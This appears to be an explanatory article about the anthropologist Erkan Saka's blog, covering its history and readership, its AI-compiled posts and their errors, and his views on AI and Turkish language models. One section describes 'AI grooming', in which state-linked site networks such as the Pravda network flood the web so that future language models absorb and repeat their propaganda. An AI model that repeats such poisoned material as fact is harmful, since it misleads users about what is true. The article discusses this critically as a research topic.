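# Erkan Saka's blog, Erkan's Field Diary, and its coverage of AI

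## What is Erkan's Field Diary, who reads it and who has cited it?

Erkan's Field Diary is a blog about Turkey, Europe and digital culture by Erkan Saka, a media anthropologist at Istanbul Bilgi University. Saka started it in June 2004, as a doctoral student on fieldwork in Istanbul, and in November 2026 he was still posting several times a week, mostly in English. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of his regular subjects. Many of his recent posts on AI are AI-compiled, meaning that a tool such as ChatGPT or Claude researched, summarised or formatted the text and Saka says so in the post. Readers who want to know what he thinks therefore have to separate his own words from generated ones.

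Saka studied sociology at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and then took a doctorate in anthropology at Rice University in Houston, which he attended from 2001 to 2009, according to his *CV*. He has taught at Istanbul Bilgi University since 2004, at first as a teaching assistant, and is now a professor, according to his staff page, *Erkan Saka*. Much of his academic work concerns political trolling, citizen journalism and disinformation. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, calls him a "longtime political blogger" in its profile, *Erkan Saka*, and says he recently directed an AI literacy project with funding from Google Türkiye. That funding is relevant when he writes about AI companies.

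The June 2004 date comes from two short biographies. One is at Global Voices, an international network of volunteer writers who report on blogs and social media, and the other is in *Erkan Saka*, a speaker page from the 2016 re:publica conference. Their wording is nearly identical, so Saka probably supplied it himself.

### A field diary in public

Saka's dissertation was about how senior Turkish journalists presented the European Union to the Turkish public while Turkey was negotiating for membership. One of his professors advised him to blog about the work. *Blogging as a research tool for ethnographic fieldwork* (2008), his paper describing how the blog began, remains the best account of what he wanted from it. In the early posts he mostly complained about being in the field and about failed attempts to meet people. He stopped posting towards the end of the summer of 2004. About ten days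 later, a political scientist in Spain, whose project was funded by the Spanish foreign ministry, wrote to ask why and said he was sorry to lose a good source of news on Turkey.

After Saka resumed the diary, he added links to news sources, then used it to chronicle events related to his thesis topic. He later also covered football, music, literature and what he called cyberculture, which continued to interest him after the dissertation.

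He wrote the first version of the paper in 2006 for a conference of the Association of Internet Researchers in Brisbane. In May 2008 he presented it in an online seminar run by the Media Anthropology Network of the European Association of Social Anthropologists (EASA), whose members discuss a paper by mailing list for two weeks.

Anthropologists normally take notes in the field and interpret them after they leave, and by the time a monograph appears, much of it is out of date. Saka calls this the anxiety of being "after the fact". A blogger interprets events while they are still unfolding, and can revise those interpretations publicly. Saka's ideas on the Kurdish question changed over four years, sometimes radically, and his posts record the changes.

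Saka's posts also draw reactions from people other than colleagues. He once summarised news about a former Greek prime minister's book, which dealt in part with the Kardak crisis, a dispute between Greece and Turkey over two islets. Someone quoted the post in a discussion forum, and nationalist readers began to visit the blog. On the Armenian genocide debate, he "spent incredible time to be neutral". A neoconservative blogger implied, without giving evidence, that he was anti-American. Saka treats such encounters as a form of accountability because he had to rethink his positions in front of people with a stake in them, while a doctoral student needs to satisfy only an advisor and a few readers.

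Blogging also gave Saka discipline as a writer. Blog software orders posts by date, which makes gaps visible, and he found that a gap made him anxious about the fieldwork itself. The habit pushed him to turn fragments of notes into something a stranger could follow. When he had no will left to interview anyone, he could still share news and commentary.

The blog also helped Saka make contacts. A newspaper columnist showed it to his chief editor, who immediately asked for Saka's contact details, and at least twice an interviewee knew the blog before Saka mentioned it. Nearly all of this is based on Saka's own experience and some literature on blogging and journalism. He concedes that he is describing an ideal type, and he proposes blogging as a supplement to existing methods.

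### Stevens's reply

The seminar's discussant was Mary Stevens of University College London, who had kept a research blog during her own doctoral work on a new museum of immigration in Paris. In *Comments on Erkan Saka's paper*, Stevens (2008) admired the blog but strongly criticized the paper.

Stevens's main substantive objection was that blogging makes analysis public but doesn't make it happen sooner. A post has readers and links that a private field memo lacks, but its content may be the same. This weakens Saka's point about immediacy, because a notebook would also have recorded his changing views on the Kurdish question. It weakens his point about feedback much less, because a notebook would not have drawn responses from angry nationalists or a worried professor in Spain. Stevens also doubted that visibility always helps, since her own informants had trusted her partly because they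 could see what she left out of her blog. She wanted to know which opportunities Saka had lost because of his blog, whether a woman in his position could have exposed herself as freely, and what it meant for a media scholar to carry advertisements from businesses in Turkey.

Stevens also made a more serious charge, that Saka had plagiarised himself. When she started her own blog she had come across the Brisbane text, which he had left online as a public document, and she now found that the two papers "share well over ninety per cent of their content". The abstract and structure were identical, and he did not mention the earlier version anywhere. His "last fall" referred to the autumn of 2005. Stevens said that such self-plagiarism helped those who distrusted online scholarship to make their case.

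Saka answered the same day on the seminar's mailing list (EASA Media Anthropology Network, *E-Seminar on Erkan Saka's working paper*, 2008). He wrote that he had never meant to hide the earlier text and that perhaps he should have mentioned it. He said he had been unable to travel to Brisbane, so he had neither presented the paper nor listed it as a presentation on his CV, and that the seminar was its first peer review. However, Lorenz Khazaleh, who runs the anthropology site antropologi.info, wrote in *Paper by Erkan Saka* (2006) that Saka had presented the paper in Brisbane six weeks earlier. Saka was in a better position to know, and Khazaleh may have relied on the conference programme.

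The 2008 text contains some new material. Saka quotes blog posts from April and May of that year, and a note in brackets states that his visitor statistics are two years old and gives a newer figure. Stevens was therefore a little too harsh about the outdated numbers. She was right about the unacknowledged reuse, and Saka more or less admitted it.

### English, with some Turkish

Stevens also observed that Saka wrote "exclusively in English", while many of his readers presumably spoke Turkish. She asked whether English let him write about certain topics more freely.

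In the seminar, Saka gave mostly practical reasons for writing in English. He had been educated in English since high school, he wrote better in it, and his first audience was the anthropology department at Rice. He said English also kept away some "banal nationalists". He denied using it out of fear, and pointed out that the most threatening anti-Western nationalists belonged to Turkey's best-educated circles and that some of them followed the blog anyway. Based on four years of feedback, he said most of his regular readers were not Turkish speakers.

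The blog is no longer exclusively in English. In November 2026 the list of categories on Saka's tag page *Yapay Zekâ* (Turkish for artificial intelligence) included one named TURKISH, with 1,603 posts. The name most likely refers to the language of the posts, since Turkish society, politics, foreign policy and the economy have their own categories. Guests wrote at least some of the Turkish text. The same list has 300 posts under the name of the political scientist Cengiz Aktar, and a backup copy of the blog from June 2015 (Saka, 2015) includes one of his columns under a Turkish headline. It is unclear how many of the 1,603 posts are by guests and how many are by Saka himself.

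Saka's posts on AI appear to be overwhelmingly in English. His tag *ai governance* includes the text of a keynote he gave at Bilgi in May 2026, and his tag *Artificial intelligence* includes the July 2026 announcement of his chapter in a handbook on anthropology and AI. Both are in English, as are posts from the same period on AI glasses, a ban on the chatbot Grok in Turkey and the company Anthropic. These posts are too few to estimate a percentage, and the archive may well contain a Turkish one.

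Saka often speaks in Turkish and then blogs about it in English. On 14 November 2026 he gave a talk in Samsun titled *Gerçeği Kim Yazıyor?* ("Who Writes the Truth?"), and two days later he posted notes on it in English. He did much the same in *My Sunday morning appearance at Habertürk TV on AI* (2024). These posts make his views on AI available to readers who don't know Turkish. The Samsun post has tags in both languages, so someone browsing by a Turkish tag will also find the English text.

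### Readers

The best readership figures date from 2005 to 2008. Stevens put the total at more than half a million visits between July 2005 and May 2008, but cautioned that visits are not the same as readers, because someone who returns every day is counted each time. Saka, using the counter Sitemeter, reported about 240 visits a day in 2006 and 1,200 a day by May 2008. The two accounts are roughly consistent, since half a million visits over those 34 months averages a little under 500 a day, which is plausible for a site growing from 240 to 1,200. In August 2007 he had to move the blog from Rice's servers to a commercial host because of the traffic. Stevens imagined that the blog earned an impressive advertising income, but Saka replied that the revenue was "very humble".

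Stevens suspected that anthropologists were by then a minority of the audience. Saka was posting about three times a day but only about once a week under anthropology, and Stevens had first heard of the blog from a web designer in Brussels who wrote about European politics. Saka himself mentions journalists, graduate students, academics from other fields and some of his own students as readers. Owen Wiltshire, who was researching anthropology blogs, told the seminar that he had followed the Field Diary for a semester. There is some evidence of academic readers in recent years as well. On the page with his *A Look at Social Media Bans for Young Teens*, Saka recommends an article on cybernetics in Turkey by Joakim Parslow, who Saka says "knows this blog well".

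In November 2026 the blog's email subscription box invited visitors to join "11.3K other subscribers". This is a large number for an academic's personal blog, but it counts people who at some point asked to be notified of new posts by email, not visits like the 2008 figure. It does not show how many of them open the messages, and it does not distinguish those who signed up years ago for news on Turkey and the EU from those who came for AI. The blog's pages offer no separate newsletter, and none appears among the side projects Saka lists there, such as an archive of the Gezi Park protests and a database of Turkish elections.

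### Citations of the blog

People read the Field Diary more than they linked to it even in its early years. In Saka's 2006 figures, his blog drew 240 visits a day, while two friends' blogs drew 75 and 45. Technorati, a blog search engine that ranked sites largely by incoming links, still placed his far below both.

Saka says the *Financial Times* printed a passage on its back page on 9 January 2006 from a post in which he worried about bird flu while stuck at home. Later that year Khazaleh introduced him as "one of the most active blogging anthropologists" and summarised the Brisbane paper, but focused more on that essay about blogging than on anything on the blog.

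Global Voices cited the blog at least three times. In April 2007 the roundup *Turkey is Typing…Keeping up with the Komşuluk* quoted Saka's view that President Sezer had made a largely symbolic office more powerful and more partisan. In July 2008 *turkey freedom train* quoted his objection to a human rights campaign by the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and in the same month Global Voices pointed its readers to his post about a young man it called Turkey's first gay honour killing victim. Saka later wrote articles for Global Voices himself, including some on the 2015 general election, but these do not count as citations.

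The blog came closest to a prize in November 2008, when Savage Minds, then a leading group blog in anthropology, held its first awards. Saka told his readers that the Field Diary was one of seven nominees for best anthropology blog and was third in the voting at that point. He also mentioned that the *Christian Science Monitor* had quoted him in an article by Yigal Schleifer, a journalist in Istanbul, though the quotation may not have come from the blog.

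All of these mentions date from the years when bloggers routinely linked to one another, and none concerns AI. Scholars have discussed his paper about blogging, but it is unclear whether they also cite individual posts. His Google Scholar profile has passed 1,500 citations, according to *A Personal Recap of 2025*, but those are citations of his academic publications. A news search for Saka's name together with *yapay zekâ* finds no outside page that cites his posts on AI. The search would miss a footnote in a journal or a link from an English-language blog, so someone may have cited them, but there is no evidence of it.

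### Saka in the press

Journalists consult Saka about AI, and he records the results on the blog. The fullest list is in the same recap, which he had ChatGPT and Claude assemble from his posts, calendar and saved links. The recap needs some caution because its text switches between "I" and "Erkan". It also places an appearance on the CNBC-e programme *Teknokolik* in late February in one passage and on 2 March in another.

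With that caveat, Saka appeared on *Teknokolik* twice in 2025, the first time to discuss generative AI and education. In April he spoke on NTV about AI literacy and misinformation, and on TV100 about users leaving large social media platforms. In May *Hürriyet* published a full interview with him on the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and in November it quoted him on Zohran Mamdani's digital campaign for mayor of New York. According to a post that now appears near Saka's *A video*, on AI glasses, the state news agency Anadolu also covered a panel on AI and disinformation at which he spoke.

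The post on his October 2024 Habertürk appearance, for example, consists of time-stamped notes in English. According to these notes, he argued that blocking digital platforms hurts ordinary users while criminals find other routes, and he mentioned work at TÜBİTAK, Turkey's state research council, on AI models for the Turkish language. The notes also describe him as "a prominent figure in technology", which is unlikely to be his own phrase.

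These invitations are good evidence that Turkish newsrooms regard Saka as someone to call about AI, but much weaker evidence about the blog. A producer could have found him through his work as a professor of media, the television show he has presented, SosyalKafa, or the columns he has written since 2012 for the news sites T24 and P24.

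## How does the blog report on AI, and how did that coverage grow after 2022?

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI appeared on the blog mostly in link roundups, posts in which Saka gathered links and excerpts from other sites with little or no comment. He had been posting roundups since at least October 2009, when Saka (2009) published one on Turkish politics. A few days earlier he had posted one on cyberculture, which began with an item copied from the group blog Boing Boing about the White House website's move to open-source software.

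### AI in the old roundups

By 2015 the technology roundups had a standing title, "Cyberculture agenda". The 4 December 2015 roundup is a good baseline because AI is in its headline (Saka, 2015). The first of its seven items, from the technology site The Next Web, was about Wikipedia using AI to get more people writing articles. The second, from Boing Boing, was about studies of how algorithms magnify bias, for example by showing ads for police background checks next to searches for black names. The other five were about Iran's supreme leader on social media, floods in Chennai, a fundraiser for the anonymity tool Tor, billionaire philanthropy and the messaging app Signal.

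Saka wrote only the headline of the post. Boing Boing had titled its piece "Racist algorithms: how Big Data makes bias seem objective". Saka changed this to "Big Data might justify racism in wrong hands", which moves some of the blame from the algorithm to its user. The headline is the only opinion in the post, but eight words are weak evidence of his views.

Other roundups also had AI items, usually further down. The one on 29 June 2015 had about twenty items, including Google's "Inceptionism" experiment, in which researchers altered the layers of a neural network to get strange results (Erkan's Field Diary, 2015). In March 2016, *Cyberculture agenda* included the Microsoft chatbot that trolls had turned into a neo-Nazi within hours, and a paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo on robots in American case law (Saka, 2016). That July, *Cyberculture agenda* had one line on a Microsoft "AI Olympics"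 (Erkan's Field Diary, 2016). A Pew report on algorithms led *#Cyberculture agenda* on 14 February 2017 (Saka, 2017). The roundups were still running in April 2018, when *#Cyberculture agenda* linked to a guide to spotting deepfakes (Saka, 2018).

AI was rarely the lead topic, though. Saka's *Cyberculture agenda* has thirteen of these roundups in one list of posts from early 2015 to July 2016, and only the December 2015 one mentions AI in its headline. Surveillance, hacking and social media come up far more often.

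### What an AI post looks like now

The posts tagged "Artificial intelligence" best show the blog's current formats. The 30 newest are dated from 1 March to 16 November 2026. Eleven of them share videos, and seven come from talks or conference presentations that Saka gave.

In most of the video posts, Saka embeds a YouTube video and adds a list of key points. In at least six of the eleven posts, the list comes from Merlin AI, a browser plugin that summarises videos and articles. On 20 May 2026, for example, he posted two videos on companies that had replaced workers with AI and regretted it. According to Merlin's key points, the fast-food chain Taco Bell had put AI into more than 500 American restaurants to reduce order errors, but it sometimes made the errors worse. Saka occasionally adds a line of his own. Above a video on the decline of consulting firms, he wrote that "nobody will cry"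 for them but that they would continue to profit.

Numbers in these posts have come through several intermediaries. A post of 25 February 2026 on Saka's tag page *ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's market share fell from 86% to 65% in a year. Somebody estimated that figure, the maker of the video repeated it, Merlin extracted it, and Saka published the result. The original estimate would be a better source for the figure than the post.

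Saka also uses AI tools to produce reports. In spring 2026 he read in the *Guardian* that Microsoft and other American companies had lobbied the European Commission to keep data centre emissions confidential, and he "asked Perplexity to do a roundup". Perplexity is an AI search engine that writes answers with citations. Saka had also called his 2009 link collections roundups, but those used the journalists' own sentences, usually under the outlet's name. Perplexity writes new sentences from several sources, so a mistake can come from any of them or from Perplexity itself. During the war involving Iran, Israel and the United States, he had ChatGPT's "deep research" mode collect propaganda from all sides "for the record".

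The talks are closer to Saka's own work. His keynote of 9 May 2026 at Bilgi has the note "Formatted by using Claude.ai" at the top, referring to Anthropic's chatbot. "Formatted" could mean anything from adding headings to a finished text to writing paragraphs from rough notes. After a question-and-answer session at a media literacy summit in Cyprus, he asked Claude to format his answers and warned that the result "misses the anecdotes and lively occasions", so Claude had clearly done more than layout. In *How AI Reshapes Our Access to Knowledge* (2025), Saka used the same verb without mentioning a tool, writing that he had "formatted my speech notes into content for this blog". In all three cases, the arguments are safe to attribute to him, but the exact wording may not be his.

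He also publishes his course reading lists, which are a better sign of what a professor cares about than a shared video. Erkan's Field Diary's *#cyberculture agenda* (2017), in the February 2017 pages of the backup copy, includes the full list for his graduate course on cyberculture. That semester's subject was web history and digital archiving, and no title on the list mentions AI. When he revised his digital anthropology readings for autumn 2026, he remarked on a "rising- and unsurprising- interest in AI". The comparison is loose because the two courses differ.

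Saka's voice is clearest in his short comments on the news. When the data analytics company Palantir published a manifesto on X in spring 2026, he responded the same day with "a few early comments", beginning with "This is the nationalist turn."

### SosyalKafa

Saka and his partner Sinem present a show called SosyalKafa, which now runs on YouTube and has a category of 82 posts on the blog. They revived the show in August 2025, after a long break, with two episodes about AI.

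The first, on 8 August, updated earlier advice on AI tools for academics, a topic Saka had covered alone in a video of more than an hour and a half in June 2023. *My Video on Academic AI Tools* (Saka, 2023) listed over thirty tools and websites, including Google's chatbot Bard but not ChatGPT. *Our new video on academic AI tools at SosyalKafa* (Saka, 2025), which includes an English summary of the episode, describes ChatGPT as a top choice for research and writing. The hosts discussed a ChatGPT query about the planned Istanbul canal that returned detailed answers, with sources, on the environmental, political and economic effects. They also talked about how subscriptions affect a family budget and how two people who phrase the same question differently may get different answers.

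Both videos are in Turkish, so readers who don't know Turkish depend on the summaries. These contain odd mistakes that a reader who knows the tools can correct but a newcomer looking for advice could not. The 2025 summary recommends "cloud applications" for customising one's writing style, which almost certainly means Claude, since the words sound similar. "Perplex Labs" is presumably a Perplexity product. In the 2023 summary, which Saka credits to Merlin, Perplexity seems to have become "Purple xide".

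For the second episode, Saka and Sinem interviewed Furkan Şahin, one of the four people behind Seren Ay, a virtual influencer on Instagram. Saka (2025) gives the highlights in English in *Another SosyalKafa video*. Şahin's team created her for an online shop because human influencers were expensive and they wanted control over the brand's image. She soon became better known than the shop. She reached the top ten of Miss AI, a beauty contest for AI-generated characters, which led to a partnership with a British agency. The team avoids giving her a detailed backstory so that she can react to current events, such as a Jennifer Lopez concert.

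Şahin estimated that about half of the direct messages to the account come from people who think Seren Ay is real, a figure that nobody outside the team can verify. The team avoids answering them, to keep her mysterious. However, he was uncomfortable with lifelike AI images of dead public figures such as Atatürk, and wanted clearer ethical and legal rules. Unlike the video posts, the episode gives readers an interview that Saka and Sinem conducted themselves. The post also calls Seren Ay Turkey's "first and only AI influencer", a claim that needs a source other than an interview with her makers.

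### How much did the coverage grow?

The blog's archive menu gives the number of posts for each month. Added up by year, Saka's output looks like this:

| Year | Posts |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 474 |
| 2018 | 447 |
| 2019 | 313 |
| 2020 | 385 |
| 2021 | 250 |
| 2022 | 210 |
| 2023 | 233 |
| 2024 | 306 |
| 2025 | 330 |
| 2026, to 16 November | 230 |

The blog's output rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The jump came in the middle of 2024, with 104 posts in the first half of that year and 202 in the second. This timing does not fit well with ChatGPT's release as the cause, since Saka published only 23 more posts in 2023, the first full year after the release, than in 2022. The blog had 219 posts in the first ten months of 2026, down from 279 in the same months of 2025.

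These totals include posts on all his topics, from Turkish politics to football. AI tools may explain some of the rise, since summaries made with them take very little time. But link roundups were also quick to make, and he published far more posts in 2017 without AI tools.

AI posts alone are harder to count. The blog had 184 posts from 1 March to 16 November 2026, and 30 of them, about one in six, were under "Artificial intelligence". Half of the 30 date from March to early May, when they made up more than a quarter of all posts. The other half appeared over the following six months, when they made up about one in nine. Because this count covers only 2026, it can't show whether AI coverage has grown since 2022.

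The tags are also inconsistent. "AI" is a separate tag from "Artificial intelligence", and Saka uses it much less. The 15 newest posts tagged "AI" go back more than two years, during which he published over 600 posts. Counting only that tag would suggest that fewer than one post in forty is about AI. The Turkish tag "Yapay Zekâ" has a single post.

Some posts that are clearly about AI carry neither of the English tags. A video post of 5 July 2026 on Meta's retreat from open AI models lacks both, though it appears on Saka's *generative AI* tag page. His 18 May report on an AI workshop for journalists in Adana is also missing from the "Artificial intelligence" page. That page does include a nostalgic post about the television series *Knight Rider* and a video on how Google Maps works.

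Saka also uses many tags now. His August 2026 post on data centres has 19 and his November post on the Samsun talk has 23, which makes recent posts more likely to turn up in a search for AI. The surviving copies of the 2015 roundups have no subject tags, though the backup process may have removed them. Either way, a count by tag would probably exaggerate the growth in AI coverage.

The change in format is better evidence, as AI went from an occasional item in someone else's words to the subject of whole posts. Saka's public speaking explains part of this change. In 2025 he gave talks or training sessions on AI in April, May, November and December, and at least four of them became posts. It is fairly safe to say that AI coverage grew a lot after 2022, but it is not possible to give a yearly rate.

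### Authorship and the 2025 recap

An increase in posts about AI does not mean that Saka wrote more himself. *A Personal Recap of 2025* shows how a reader can take this into account, because Saka is unusually open about how he made it.

Saka says at the top that he used "only AI tools", ChatGPT and Claude, to organise and summarise his material. Readers don't know which tool wrote which passage or how much he corrected.

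Very little of the text can safely be quoted as Saka's own words. He chose to publish it and presumably wrote the opening explanation. An entry on a winter school is followed by a note in square brackets that the organisers had cancelled it. Saka almost certainly added this note, so he read at least that entry. The use of "I" doesn't show that he wrote a passage, because he says AI tools also produced the first-person passages, such as "I spent considerable time transforming fragmented lecture notes".

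According to the recap, Saka "solidified his standing as a leading new media academic in Turkey" and is "one of the authoritative voices" in his field. A chatbot probably wrote this praise, so it would be unfair to quote it as boasting, though Saka left it in. The footnote for "one of the authoritative voices" leads to one of his own LinkedIn posts.

The recap's facts need checking against dated posts or outside sources, because some can't be right. According to the recap, Saka was in Gaziantep on 28 May "on Europe Day", but Europe Day is 9 May, when the recap places him in Trabzon. According to an entry for December, he spent much of 2025 coordinating an edited book on generative AI, but the publisher had released it in late 2024. The recap also gives 11 August as the date the Seren Ay interview "aired", but that is the date of the blog post, which describes the interview only as recent.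 The tools may have used the date of a post as the date of the event. Each error is minor, but people would consult a recap for this kind of detail.

Many of the footnotes do little to help readers check the recap's entries. Most link to Saka's own pages, and several link to numbered archive pages such as "Page 2 of 128", whose contents change whenever he publishes a new post. One of the few outside sources is the Anadolu news agency's page on its journalism training, where Saka taught a session on AI in December. For that entry, readers can cite the agency's page, which is a better source than the recap.

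Not every post includes such an explanation. In *Müzeverse in İstanbul*, Saka describes a virtual reality museum he had visited. Three footnote numbers follow the description, as they often do in text from an AI search engine. In the next sentence, which has no footnotes, he writes that he believes in the potential of virtual reality but finds it "a bit impractical". That opinion is surely his, but he probably didn't write the description, and the opening of the post credits no tool.

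## Which AI themes does Saka return to?

Saka returns to three subjects in his talks and posts on AI: who decides what counts as true when people get their answers from AI, how AI looks from a country such as Turkey that mostly imports it, and what AI means for universities and research. He gave the most detailed talks in 2026. The posts based on them are the best guide to his views, although Claude helped with the wording of at least one.

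### Truth and AI grooming

On 28 April 2026 Saka gave a keynote at Istanbul Aydın University, at a communication symposium about the move from democracy to "infocracy", where the management of information displaces public deliberation. In *Whose Truth Gets Optimized?* (2026), the edited text of the talk, he accepts the idea but objects that it treats everyone as starting from the same position. AI models are trained mostly on English text that reflects Western institutions, so people who rely on them also take on Western assumptions about which sources are credible and which events matter. He calls this epistemic colonialism.

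Saka doesn't want to call AI systems biased, because bias implies a departure from a neutral standard. He thinks there isn't one, since every system starts from somebody's idea of what counts as knowledge. This is convincing for questions such as which historical events deserve attention, but less so for plain facts, because a model that gives the wrong date for an election is wrong by anyone's standard.

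He also compares training data to a literary canon, the works that schools teach and critics use to judge others. The "algorithmic canon" is harder to challenge because users can't see it and companies present it as a technical matter.

AI grooming is Saka's term for attempts by states, or groups close to them, to tamper with this canon. They publish large amounts of material online so that AI companies will collect it and train future models on it. Those models may then repeat it to people who have never visited the original sites. His main example is the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that imitate local news outlets. Researchers generally describe the network as pro-Russian. Saka thinks the people behind it care more about what future models will treat as knowledge than about persuading current readers.

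Saka's writing on AI grooming extends his earlier work on disinformation. He did fieldwork on political trolls in Turkey, and the Social Science Research Council lists a 2019 book of his on citizen journalism, trolling and fake news. Trolls try to influence the people who read their posts, but in AI grooming the same kind of actor targets the model, and people later see the result in a chatbot's answer, perhaps with no sign of where it came from. Saka concludes that fact-checking, content moderation and media literacy all come too late, because a model may have absorbed a false article before anyone flags it.

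The distinction is useful, but he overstates how ineffective the usual remedies are. AI companies can leave sites that fact-checkers have identified out of their training data, though copies on other sites will slip through. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and a company can remove a known propaganda site from those searches without retraining the model. Saka also gives no figures on how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. The network's size is good evidence that it is trying to influence chatbots, but only weak evidence that this is working.

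Saka rejects the idea of a neutral standard, but if every training corpus reflects someone's view of the world, it isn't obvious why the Pravda network "pollutes" a corpus while a Western newspaper merely skews it. He seems to distinguish the two by intent, since grooming is deliberate, while epistemic colonialism results from how companies build their systems. A simpler answer is that the network publishes falsehoods under a false identity, but that relies on the ordinary idea of truth that he wanted to complicate.

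By November he seems to have been thinking more about search engines. His Samsun talk, at a local TED-style event called TEDxAtakum, dealt with how AI-generated answers change what people hold in common. The organisers had given him the concept of "reality". Saka tagged his notes with AI grooming, AI Overviews and AI Mode, the last two being Google features that answer searches with AI-written text. Other tags include independent media, local knowledge and "enshittification", Cory Doctorow's word for how online platforms get worse as their owners extract more value from them. Together, the tags suggest he was worried about small publishers as well as propaganda. If people read Google's summary without clicking through, a local outlet can lose the readers it needs to keep reporting.

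Saka had already stopped trusting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after an update made its answers offensive. In *Grok gone mad and banned in Türkiye* (2025), he admits that he had been using it "to get relatively objective information". Nobody had to plant anything online to change Grok's answers. His definition of AI grooming covers states and their allies, so it leaves out a chatbot's owner, who has the most direct way to change what it presents as true.

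In the Grok post, only the first two sentences and a remark under an image are clearly Saka's. The rest has stray citation numbers and missing headings, so an AI tool probably compiled it. It also gets the main fact wrong by reporting that a court ordered a nationwide block on Grok on 9 July 2025. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), published five days later, explains that the Ankara court had blocked only some of Grok's content and that people in Turkey could still use the chatbot. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Saka's own university, told Reuters that the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Saka's opening accurately mentions only "a restriction", but his headline uses the word "banned".

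### Translation and sovereign AI

In *AI Translation and Linguistic Colonialism* (2026), Saka argues that models trained mostly on English tend to work through English internally, so their Turkish can be grammatical and still sound slightly foreign. He fears that over time they will wear away local idiom and irony. The post grew out of a talk he gave to translators on 13 March 2026, which he opened with an example he sees as a symptom of this problem. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", but for years Google Translate rendered "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse". Google introduced a partial fix for a handful of languages in 2018.

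Saka calls this linguistic colonialism, though he adds that nobody is trying to erase Turkish. The effect comes from the available data, the market and engineers' decisions. That makes his use of "colonialism" easier to defend, but also much broader than usual.

Saka's numbers come from old models, though. English made up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% for Llama 2 (2023). The share of English also doesn't show how well a model writes Turkish, since a small share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. Testing current models on Turkish proverbs or irony would give much better evidence.

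Saka's favourite counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which he discusses in at least three talks from spring 2026. He gives the most detail in *My new keynote speech* (2026). More than 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, under a licence that reserves the data for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recognition model that is 92% accurate in te reo Māori. The keynote compares this accuracy figure with a 73% word error rate for OpenAI's Whisper. If Te Hiku also measured by the word, the error rates are roughly 8% for its model and 73% for Whisper.

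Saka criticises AI companies for leaving small languages out of their training data, yet he praises Te Hiku for refusing to hand over its data. These positions are consistent if the issue is who controls the data. Te Hiku's example is hard for Turkey to follow, though, because Te Hiku had an archive it could withhold, while AI companies have been able to collect Turkish text from the open web for years.

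Saka proposes the role of "cultural auditor" for translators. Companies increasingly have a machine translate first and pay a person to correct the result. Saka thinks this person also catches the model's biases and restores nuances it has lost, which he calls a political act. But a correction improves only one text unless the company trains a model on it, in which case the translator has given the company the kind of data that Te Hiku keeps for itself.

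Sovereign AI, meaning models and infrastructure that a country builds or controls itself, is the official Turkish response to this dependence. Saka has followed it since at least his post on Apertus, an open-source model that Switzerland released in September 2025. In the translation talk he discusses two Turkish projects. The T3 Foundation developed T3 AI with the drone manufacturer Baykar and presents it as "ethical AI", and BİLGEM, a research centre of the state research council TÜBİTAK, is working on another Turkish model. Saka recognises a real wish for a model that knows Turkish proverbs and references. But the backers include state institutions, the defence industry and major media organisations, and he asks whether such a project frees Turkish speakers from foreign companies only to concentrate power at home. A month later he added that a Turkish model might simply copy the dominant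 approach in another language.

He was gentler about Turna.ai, a smaller project. In October 2025 a reporter asked him to comment on its launch because its answers had reminded people of Grok's. He hadn't followed the launch, so he asked ChatGPT to research it and published the result as *A deep look at the TURNA LLM from Türkiye* (2025). He gives his own view in one sentence, saying that users "should not be harsh on this open-source initiative". T3 AI is also open source, so openness alone doesn't satisfy him. He probably treats the two projects differently because of who backs them, though one sentence is little evidence.

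The ChatGPT part of that post mixes up two models. *TURNA* (Uludoğan, Balal and colleagues, 2024) presents a research model of the same name from Boğaziçi University, designed for understanding and generating Turkish. Most of the post is about Kumru-2B, which the company VNGRS released in October 2025. The confusion is understandable, since VNGRS also uses the name Turna AI and Melikşah Türker worked on both models. The post includes some of the public's reaction to Kumru, such as forum users mocking it for sticking with 9 as the answer to 3 + 3×5, but everything else in it needs checking against another source.

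### Fieldwork on Turkish models

Saka is now studying these projects himself. In *New Fieldwork begins!* (2026), posted on 9 February, he wrote that he would follow the development of Turkish language models at several sites and was still working on access. He had already been to a workshop at a public scientific institution, where one question was "Why should we produce Turkish models?" He also noticed a young developer in a hoodie with the words "Anatolian pars", the local leopard and a symbol of strength and regional pride. This small detail fits his suspicion that nationalism is part of the appeal.

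He presented early results at the EASA conference in Poznań on 23 July. *Sovereign AI and the reproduction of algorithmic power* (2026) draws on policy documents, institutional deliberations and fieldwork on TÜBİTAK's model, according to its abstract. He argues that sovereign AI projects still depend on global supply chains, training data and computing infrastructure, and often share the big companies' faith in technical solutions. They can also give the state new means of surveillance in the name of national interest. But he reports "frictions", moments when people involved push a project in a more pluralistic direction.

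The abstract gives no example of such a moment or of surveillance. The fieldwork had begun less than six months before he spoke, and scholars usually submit abstracts well before a conference. The argument is plausible but, for now, closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

Three days after the conference talk, Saka (2026) announced "the first substantive publication in my new research field", a chapter called "Localizing the AI: an ethnography of balancing acts between the stakeholders in the periphery". It is chapter 11 of Sahana Udupa and Peter Hervik's open-access *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His announcement includes the book's table of contents but not the chapter's findings. The title suggests that the chapter is about people in Turkey who have to reconcile competing interests to use AI locally.

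The chapter probably grew out of two earlier texts on that subject. One is a Turkish report, *Sosyal Fayda için Yapay Zeka* (2024) ("AI for Social Good"), on a closed meeting of charities, academics and technologists at Bilgi on 5 December 2023. Saka ran the meeting with his colleague Suncem Koçer, recorded it with the participants' consent and worked from the transcripts. The other is the abstract of his July 2024 conference contribution, *Negotiating local knowledge with the AI*, which describes research on AI in Turkey's leading NGOs.

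The main finding in both is that Turkish NGOs worry more about a lack of data than about biased data. One academic at the meeting was building an index of Istanbul's sustainability and had to collect figures separately from the health directorate, the police and the weather service. Others complained that tools available for English did not exist for Turkish. Public bodies hold much of the data NGOs need and are often reluctant to release it. NGOs also have to decide whether to share their own data or keep it as an advantage over others competing for the same funds.

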